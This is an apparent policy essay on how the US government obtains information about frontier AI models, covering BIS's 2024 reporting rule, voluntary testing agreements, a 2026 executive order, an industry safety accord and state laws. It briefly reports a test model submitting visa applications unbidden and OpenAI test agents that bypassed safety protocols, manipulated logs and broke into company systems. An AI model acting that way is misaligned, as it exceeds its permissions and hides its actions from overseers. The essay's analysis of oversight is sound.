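If no soldier or spy ever used a foundation model, BIS would have had much less reason to ask about supply, but just as much reason to ask about biological weapons. So the critics seem largely right that military use doesn't justify asking about dangerous-capability tests, and largely wrong about the questions on plans and hardware. The government may still have had other good reasons to ask about dangerous capabilities.

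BIS could have answered the charge by dropping the safety questions. SIIA asked for something close to this when it urged the bureau to collect only records "narrowly tailored" to national defense. In that sense, the charge is a complaint about the rule's design. But most of the nonprofits that supported the rule cared more about the safety questions than anything else in it, and the rule would have lost much of its support without those questions.

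### The burden on companies

If 15 companies had to report, the top of BIS's range of zero to 15, its estimate of 5,000 hours a year in total comes to:

5,000 hours ÷ 15 companies ≈ 333 hours per company per year

That is about 83 hours for each quarterly report, or roughly two weeks' work for one person. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) called 333 hours the maximum per company, which is the wrong way around. If the total is fixed, having fewer companies means more work for each:

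| Companies reporting | Hours per company per year | Hours per quarterly report |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | 83 |
| 10 | 500 | 125 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1,250 |

The bottom of BIS's range would leave nobody to do the estimated 5,000 hours of work, so the bureau probably did not consider carefully whether the two numbers were consistent.

All three trade associations said the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) estimate of 333 hours was too low. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) said it "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said a company would have to coordinate the staff who run its computing infrastructure, build its models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing, along with the lawyers who support them. This is plausible, and even BIS's own figure is far above normal for its surveys. It is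 about 24 times the 14 hours per response that BIS estimated on an older form. But none of the associations offered its own estimate.

Suppose BIS was wrong by a factor of ten. Each company would then spend 3,333 hours a year, which is less than two full-time jobs. Even at $500 an hour, the cost would be about $1.7 million. For comparison, take a chip that can do 10^15 operations per second, run it at 40% of its peak, and rent it for $2 an hour. All three figures are assumptions, but reasonable ones for 2024:

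10^26 operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 operations per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $139 million

The reports would therefore cost slightly more than 1% as much as a single training run at the threshold, or about 0.1% by BIS's own estimate.

The same arithmetic gives little reason to share SIIA's fear that the rule would weigh on start-ups, including those serving national security agencies. A start-up would not have to report anything until it spent something like $139 million on one training run or acquired a cluster equivalent to 100,000 of these chips. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, had a better point about open-source models, which anyone can download. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) asked BIS to consider adjusting the requirements for these models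 to avoid putting them at a disadvantage. Questions about how a company protects a model's weights make little sense once it has published them.

Critics also feared that the rule would discourage development. Chilson thought that companies might keep their models below the threshold or move abroad. Staying below the threshold seems unlikely, because a company would have to give up its most capable models to avoid some paperwork. Moving abroad would not have been simple, since the rule also applied to US citizens and companies' branches overseas. Huddleston told the subcommittee that innovators would have to seek the government's permission, but neither the order nor the later proposal required this. A company that had notified BIS could start training without waiting for an answer.

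Mehra compared the order's requirements to tying one's own shoelaces together at the start of a race. The $214 billion in revenue she cites is evidence against this, because the market earned it while the order was in force. The evidence is not very strong, since nobody knows what companies would have earned or built without the order, but the industry does not appear to have collapsed.

NTU made a more plausible version of the argument. It thought the prospect of further government action would discourage companies and investors, and no estimate of hours can capture that effect. A company that expects reporting to turn into licensing might invest less even if the reports cost nothing. But the leading developers did not oppose mandatory reporting in their comments, and they probably would have if they thought licensing would soon follow.

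NTU also doubted that even the most advanced models could help with biological warfare, hacking or self-replication. It pointed to a $5 million prize for an AI that could match a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it was "a far road" from there to designing weapons of mass destruction. AI models have since passed the gold-medal standard, so this argument now gives little reason to think that reports would waste companies' time.

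Almost all of the burden argument concerns the 2024 design. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted annual reports. CCIA also wanted less frequent reports, as well as 60 days instead of 30 for companies to answer questions, and an option for a company whose cluster had not changed to simply confirm that it was still running. If an annual report took about as long as a quarterly one, annual reporting would cut the work by three quarters. Only the fear of later licensing is an objection to government access in principle, and it has the least evidence behind it.

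### What the critics would accept

If BIS had asked for annual reports, set an end date and limited its questions to defense, the trade associations would have had few objections left. Obernolte, Rounds and Chilson would probably still have objected, because they did not think the DPA was meant for this kind of reporting.

Mehra falls somewhere in between. She thinks a president could lawfully require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, as long as the order dealt with specific threats and real defense needs. But she would also let the president require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defense networks. This is much more intrusive than BIS's 2024 proposal, which would have required companies only to report how they trained their models.

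## The case for access by agreement

Mandatory reporting produced a single survey and ended when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the government could still learn about some companies' models through voluntary agreements. In August 2024, a few weeks before BIS proposed its rule, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. This voluntary approach is still in use, and the department has since renegotiated both agreements and signed three more.

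This is good evidence for people who think the government can find out what it needs by asking. They can also point to three measures from 2026 that are based on cooperation: an executive order, an accord with six companies and a White House task force.

### What the Commerce Department gets by asking

The department tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Google, Microsoft and xAI became new testing partners in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

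Developers frequently provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards or none. This is a big advantage over written reports. If an ordinary chatbot refuses to help plan a cyberattack, a tester can't tell whether the chatbot lacks the ability or just has good safeguards.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where government specialists can presumably use secret knowledge about weapons or hacking that they could not share with a company. Experts from other agencies can take part too.

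NIST did not name the models it had tested or describe any findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Outsiders therefore know that the testing happens but not whether it has changed any decision, a problem the January 2024 survey also had.

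### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* presented Trump's June 2 executive order as a response to Mythos and similar models. It also reported that an early draft would have made government vetting mandatory. The final version was voluntary, and officials had cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

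The order applies to "covered frontier models," but its text in the Federal Register contains no definition of them. Trump left that to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. The director decides how good a model has to be at cyber operations to count, using tests that are classified. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can then do three things:

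1. Ask the government whether a model under development is a covered one.
2. If it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
3. Work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the government may see a model well before the public does. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to some banks and power companies on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1. The government could have it from August 2, 60 days before the public release.

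The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) had 60 days to design this framework. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. A department spokesperson would not say why CAISI had no role, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. But by October, the Commerce Department was managing the reviews and had used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

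Selecting models by what they can do is more sensible in one way than the 2024 threshold of 10^26 operations, because it would include a fairly small model that is excellent at hacking and exclude a huge one that is bad at it. But officials can't test a model until some version of it exists, so they learn less about what a company plans to train next year. The tests also cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would fall outside the order if it was poor at hacking.

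The order's disclaimer covers mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits but does not mention reporting, so BIS could send developers another compulsory survey without contradicting it. The disclaimer also does not limit officials' powers under other laws, including the export controls they used against Anthropic ten days later.

The order also gives companies less legal protection than they might expect. It calls for appropriate confidentiality and protection of intellectual property, but it includes the usual disclaimer of any rights enforceable against the government. If officials mishandled a model, the company would have to rely on its own agreement with them or on some other law.

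### The framework that few people have read

The administration had a framework ready almost on time. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only potential participants would learn the details.

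Very little is known about the contents beyond what the order required. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. In October, Conner (2026) also asked, in *The Many Open Questions*, whether a participating company may still share its models with foreign governments. The answer matters to any developer that has agreed to let an allied government test its models.

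### Six companies and a set of deadlines

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company agreed to set up:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release, including whether it breaks into other systems
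- an internal team that checks that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for completing an audit.

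No report goes to the government in any of the four layers. The auditor and the safety team report to the company's own board. The accord therefore does very little directly to inform officials about frontier models, although it should mean that someone inside each company has the answers if officials ask.

Its supporters think this is enough. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, told Curi that fixed legislation would risk becoming obsolete immediately. He and other officials believe that outside audits and reports to the board have serious consequences under securities law. Presumably they mean that directors who know of a problem can't safely mislead investors about it. That may well make boards more careful, but securities law protects investors, and a flaw that matters to a radar operator might be too small to matter to shareholders.

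Some people who disliked the 2024 rule are more comfortable with this approach. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute testified against Biden's order. Cato later published *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, in which Londoño (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left other questions unanswered.

### Telling the government about breaches

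Trump announced the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, in early October, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks, including biosecurity and "dual-use applications."

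Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Of all the task force's work, this is the closest to the old reporting requirement.

The task force had already dealt with one incident. A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). That week, the task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They did not say what would happen to a company that gave late notice, and a White House account of their first meeting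 mentioned no new laws or rules.

It is too early to judge the system because Michael has not published its terms. Good terms would at least have to settle what counts as a breach, how soon a company must report it, and who else will see the report. Faisal (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies will now communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. That should be an efficient way to agree on common standards, but a company might hesitate to describe a new security hole through a group that includes its competitors.

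### Why agreement might get better information

Speed is the easiest advantage to measure. The Trump administration finished its framework 62 days after its order. The Biden administration took more than ten months after its order to propose a rule, which it never finalized. However, BIS used powers it already had to send out a compulsory survey 88 days after Biden's order. Agreement is therefore much quicker than writing a new regulation, but not much quicker than compulsion under existing powers.

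If the company takes part and 30 days is long enough, agreement can also give officials access to a model before its release, which the 2024 schedule did not guarantee.

Supporters also expect companies to be more candid under an agreement. A company facing a possible fine or prosecution will have its answers written by lawyers, who will probably answer only what BIS asked. An engineer working with government testers on a shared problem has less reason to be guarded. The unprotected models that developers give CAISI support this view, since BIS's proposal would not have required anyone to hand over a model.

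Companies are less candid, though, when the information is embarrassing. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarizes a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A company that does not act on such a warning is unlikely to volunteer it to the government.

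Agreements are also easier to change than regulations. NIST says CAISI's agreements were drafted to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI, and CAISI renegotiated the first two when the administration's priorities changed. BIS could also have changed its questions each quarter, but it would probably have needed a new rulemaking to start testing models or to replace the computing threshold with one based on models' abilities. But the next administration, or a company, can just as easily negotiate weaker terms.

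Finally, voluntary testing does not depend on the Defense Production Act, and a company that has agreed to a test is unlikely to go to court over it. BIS never had to defend its reporting rule in court, but several critics thought the Act did not allow it, and a lawsuit could have delayed the reports for years.

### The 2015 bargain on cyber threats

Congress has made voluntary disclosure more attractive before. A bank that discovers an attack on its network has information that would help other banks and the government, but sharing it could get the bank sued or attract the attention of regulators. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies may choose to share technical details of cyber threats with the government and each other, and the act protects them from lawsuits over the sharing if they follow its procedures. It also exempts the information from public records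 requests and limits how regulators can use it against the companies that provided it.

Companies seem to value the bargain. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended through 2035. A stopgap measure keeps them in force until December 11. The industries' support does not prove that the government learns enough from what they share.

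An equivalent for AI developers would suit Michael's warning system well. If someone tried to steal a model's weights, the company could tell the government at once without fear of being sued for doing so. The 2015 act probably covers that case already, because it is an ordinary cyberattack, but it would not cover a company's training plans or the results of a test involving pathogens.

Any such protection should also be narrow. The 2015 act covers the sharing of information and does not excuse whatever went wrong in the first place. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack, and a law modeled on the act would not block that suit.

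Trump can't offer this bargain alone, because an executive order can't cancel people's right to sue. Access by agreement with real incentives would therefore need Congress to pass a law, which is the same obstacle that supporters of compulsory reporting face.

### Who is missing, and what

The obvious objection is that companies can say no. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short to find the risks. Coverage is already uneven among the largest companies:

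| Company | CAISI testing agreement announced by May 2026 | Signed the September 2026 accord | Named among those at the August 4 briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every column, though Google has since had a model reviewed and other companies may have unannounced agreements. The companies most willing to cooperate may also be the ones officials need to worry about least. Unlike the 2024 rule, a voluntary system also gives officials no way to find a developer they have overlooked.

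Secrecy makes this worse. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports concerns in the industry that companies outside the August briefing may not opt in to reviews because they don't know enough about them. Fortune found that smaller and open-source developers also fear that a framework shaped by a few dominant firms will favor closed models.

For defense, the missing information matters more than the missing companies. The public terms of these arrangements deal mainly with dangerous abilities, safety controls and breaches. They do not appear to include regular reports on how many companies are planning large training runs, what kinds of models they intend to build or how much computing power they have. A developer may reveal some of this when it asks about a model under development, and military customers can ask for some of it in their contracts.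 But military use does most to justify questions about these plans and resources, while the voluntary system is stronger on safety questions.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some of the framework secret. If the NSA published its cyber tests, a developer could train a model to score just under the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which attacks American officials worry about. But these risks do not explain why the administration has also withheld the rules on who sees a company's model, what they may do with it and how long they may keep it.

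BIS published its 2024 proposal in full, so METR and the trade associations could point out real faults in it. Only a small group can check the 2026 framework, so the public has to take the administration's and the companies' word that its terms are adequate.

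## The case for disclosure under a new law, on public-safety grounds

Some people want a legal duty to disclose because officials learn nothing from a company that stays out of a voluntary system. They would base the duty on the danger that models pose to the public, so it would apply whether or not the armed forces used the models.

In September 2026, ten House members from both parties told congressional leaders that voluntary reporting was not enough. They cited an independent review of the Hugging Face hack, according to *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026). Hundreds of OpenAI's internal test agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) had organized themselves, bypassed safety protocols and manipulated log files to break into the company's systems. OpenAI did not notice for a week.

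The hack would have been just as serious if no military had ever bought an AI model. Its seriousness is a simpler reason to ask OpenAI about its safety controls than any BIS gave in 2024. This reason also limits whom the government may question, because few other products can do this kind of damage. But a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, so a reporting duty alone would not have helped during that week.

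### What the choice of ground decides

The purpose of a reporting duty affects who reads the reports and what they ask. BIS studies industries, so it wanted to know about plans and hardware. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill the ten lawmakers support, is closer to consumer protection. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), it would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules for what companies tell the public about a model's training data, its capabilities and whether it collects users' data. Customers can reasonably expect to know these things, but they should not get the detailed results of a test involving pathogens. A law about catastrophes therefore needs a recipient that can keep such results secret.

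That recipient could still be BIS. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes that Congress require developers to report tests of dangerous capabilities to the bureau, which would pass the reports to others who could prepare defenses. BIS would then ask about pathogens on Congress's instructions and would not have to present the question as part of a study of industrial capacity.

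Public-safety grounds also change which models the law covers. A safety regulator can ignore harmless models, however useful they are to the armed forces, but it must decide which models are dangerous, and that is hard. A narrow definition would miss some dangerous models, but the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad one would burden fairly benign models.

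The largest difference is that defense planners mostly use the answers to decide what to buy or fund, while a safety regulator may use them to order a company to change something. A public-safety law is therefore more likely than an industrial survey to lead to government control of companies, but legislators can debate that control openly and limit it.

### Quarterly reports on AI that builds AI

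In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The group had described a similar duty in August in its blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies. If models also take over more of the research, they could improve faster than a regulator can update its standards, while people check less and less of the work. The companies hold most of the evidence on whether this is happening, and they have commercial reasons to keep it private.

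The blueprint models its proposal on the rules for publicly traded companies, which report every quarter and soon after any major event. A developer would report quarterly on how far it had automated its research. If that changed materially between reports, the developer would have to tell the government within four business days of discovering the change. The reports would have to use figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that AI uses for autonomous research and the share of the AI's output that people examine.

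Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents used 15% of a company's research computing power in one quarter and 40% in the next, while the share of their work that people checked fell from 20% to 5%. If the company discovered these changes on a Thursday, the government would know by the following Wednesday. Under BIS's 2024 schedule, the government might have waited almost three months for the next notice, and BIS had not specifically planned to ask about them.

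The duty would cover a developer that had trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. At plausible 2024 prices, one run of that size cost about $139 million, so the spending test would have excluded almost no developer that met the computing threshold. If computing becomes half as expensive, the same run will cost about $70 million, and a company that trains nothing else that year will be exempt. The blueprint provides for regular reviews of the computing threshold. In *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the group also said it prefers to target developers because a system's abilities depend partly on the software around the model and the computing power it uses, so a list of models could miss a dangerous combination.

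The law proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would address several complaints about the 2024 rule. The reports would be confidential, and the government could not penalize a company solely for a truthful disclosure. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That is a long time in AI, but the 2024 rule had no end date. Before that deadline, the Government Accountability Office would review how well each part of the law had worked.

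The blueprint also goes far beyond disclosure. Government examiners would check each developer's safety practices against federal standards, and senior officials could temporarily halt development or recall a model in an emergency. These emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. People who feared that reporting would lead to control would be right about this plan. The group responds that the Trump administration is already preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria," so a law would restrain officials as well as companies. This is a good argument for rules and court oversight, but it does not show that the government needs all of these powers.

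### Amodei's outline

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- independent evaluators embedded in companies
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- a slower pace of development at the frontier

The first three would mainly produce information, and the others are forms of control. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government have the power to block training or releases. He opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

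Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait of 14 days, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developer intends. Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait could erase most of a company's lead, and few would accept one unless their rivals had to wait too. That is a strong reason to put the waiting period into law. It is a weaker reason to require disclosure, because disclosure is easy enough for a company to do alone, although a company with something to hide still won't disclose voluntarily.

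Supporters of a new law disagree about its contents. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized a draft bill from Anthropic over its safety standards, its methods of checking compliance and its provisions overriding state laws. Amodei narrowed the disagreement over state laws in his essay, writing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

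### What Europe, California and New York require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they designed, trained and tested them, including how much computing power they used. Developers must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request, and some of it to companies that build products on the models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of BIS's threshold, poses a "systemic risk," and its developer must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the dangers, protect the model and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

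The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, but this exclusion covers only the finished system. If a developer sells a model to the public and a contractor builds it into a radar, the radar is outside the Act, but the developer must still document the model. European officials can therefore get information about the model without making any argument about defense. However, they get it as market regulators, and the Act does not give defense ministries a right to see it.

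California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when they release a new one. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits after companies complained about the burden, according to *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53*.

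SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. A developer must consider whether a criminal could use its model to build a biological weapon, but not what the armed forces might lawfully do with it.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

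| Law or proposal | Who gets the information | Main threshold | Main reports to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposed rule | BIS | 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster | Quarterly notices of plans, then answers to BIS's questions |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint | A federal regulator, possibly in the Commerce Department | 10^26 operations and $100 million a year on training | Quarterly reports on automated research; safety incidents |
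| EU AI Act | European AI Office | 10^25 operations for the heavier duties | Documentation on request; serious incidents |
| SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Summaries of internal risks; safety incidents |
| RAISE Act | Office in New York's financial regulator | Similar to California's | Safety incidents |

The state laws show that disclosure can work without the Defense Production Act, and they avoid the dispute over that act's scope. Their main weakness is that they do little to ensure that a company's safety plan is any good, so the blueprint adds federal standards.

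Congress may yet override state safeguards. Representative Jay Obernolte, who objected to using the Defense Production Act for AI reports, has introduced the FRONTIER Act with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, the act would require safety plans and independent checks but preempt state safeguards. Obernolte's support suggests that he objected more to the 2024 rule's legal basis than to oversight of AI companies. People who want a federal law disagree about preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called a different bill, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would preempt state laws.

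The new Congress is likely to take up the subject in January. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives Democrats 256 House seats and 55 in the Senate. They would still need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require in the Senate, and many more to override a veto. The firm also expects the new majorities to use subpoenas, so Congress could demand some of this information without passing a law.

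### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can also learn about models without the government collecting anything. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the group's reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

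An independent evaluator inside a company can notice things the company would never put in a report, perhaps including a breach it has missed. Such evaluators are also better for the public than the auditors in the White House accord, who report to the company's board. People who distrust the government with sensitive data may prefer them too. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose these arrangements, and a company with worse practices can refuse them. When the two companies' leaders first committed to independent evaluators in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the government to turn the promises into enforceable safeguards.

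Published reports are also a poor way to give officials the secret details they need to prepare a defense. A law could fix this by requiring evaluators to report imminent dangers to the government, as the blueprint requires its examiners to do.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, a White House adviser and Trump's former AI czar, thinks developers should be responsible for making their models safe. He told CBS News that fears that AI could harm people were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he opposes a system of government approval and would rely on product liability, which lets injured people sue. AIAIAI.FYI reported that he called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, and argued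 that compliance costs would hit small developers hardest.

This is a weak objection to disclosure, because the thresholds exempt small developers and reports cost very little compared with a large training run. It is a stronger objection to mandatory waits, because the leader is more likely to stay ahead if every company has to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Karpf wants regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

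Liability and disclosure can also work together. A lawsuit usually comes after the damage, and the victim may need the developer's records to prove what went wrong. Under the August blueprint, companies that comply could still be sued. To limit regulatory capture, the blueprint would leave the standards to the regulator and restrict the movement of staff between companies and their examiners. The White House task force may take a riskier approach. Its chair, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

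### What military planners would still lack

Officials responsible for military supply would object that these laws leave out most of the information they need. A developer could comply with all of them without disclosing whether it planned a model that could interpret radar returns, or whether it would sell one to the armed forces. The government would also learn little about whether a model is fit for military use. A safety test might show that a model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, but such a model may also be too weak to be useful to a contractor. The EU's documentation comes closest, because it covers a model's design and testing, but it does not cover performance in battle.

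Congress could add questions about supply and reliability to a safety law, but that would revive the argument about military use and bring back its critics. It would probably be better to limit the new law to dangerous abilities and send developers an ordinary industrial survey when the armed forces have a specific supply problem.

Security is harder to divide this way. A safety regulator and a radar maker both need to know whether someone could steal or tamper with the model. If the new law barred the regulator from sharing this information with defense officials, those officials would have to get it directly from the developer.

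## Does defense depend on information it cannot get by contract?

The armed forces buy models from AI developers, so defense officials can ask developers for information directly instead of waiting for a safety regulator to pass it on, and can refuse to buy a model until its developer answers. To justify compulsory reporting on the grounds of military use, BIS therefore needed to show both that the armed forces depend on foundation models and that they need information about those models that they cannot get as a condition of sale.

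### The examples in the 2024 notice

Nearly all the evidence BIS offered seems to concern other kinds of AI. Its Federal Register footnotes cite six company publications, which, judging by their titles, cover an automated pilot, an electro-optical sensor, the processing of intercepted signals, operating without GPS, and cyber defense. Products like these usually contain specialized models. A program that flies a jet drone can't summarize a report, so it doesn't meet the legal definition's requirement that a model apply across a wide range of contexts. Both publications on cyber defense date from 2022, months before ChatGPT made large language models familiar to the public.

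BIS said only that foundation models "could" improve such products. Specialized models are usually trained with far fewer operations than the rule's threshold of 10^26, so the quarterly reports would probably have given BIS no information about the products it had cited as examples.

Still, BIS was making a forecast, and the armed forces have since adopted foundation models very quickly.

### Models that advise staff

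In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes to help with combat, intelligence and office work. CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, called this a "commercial-first approach." It was already offering commercial models through older military platforms. (The department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Newsroom America.)

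That December, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform where more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial models. Google's Gemini came first. ChatGPT and Grok followed on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

At the start of Trump's second term, only about 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI. By late September, 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and about 500,000 of them used it almost every day, a senior official said in Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026). That same week, the Pentagon's top AI officer said the platform had more than 2 million users in a single week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). The two figures are hard to reconcile, but either is more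 than half the department's personnel.

These impressive numbers are weak evidence of dependence. The Pentagon has approved GenAI.mil's models only for unclassified work, and people use ChatGPT there mostly for planning, policy, logistics and administration. If the chatbots disappeared, staff would still do tasks such as filling in travel forms, but more slowly. One official said that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

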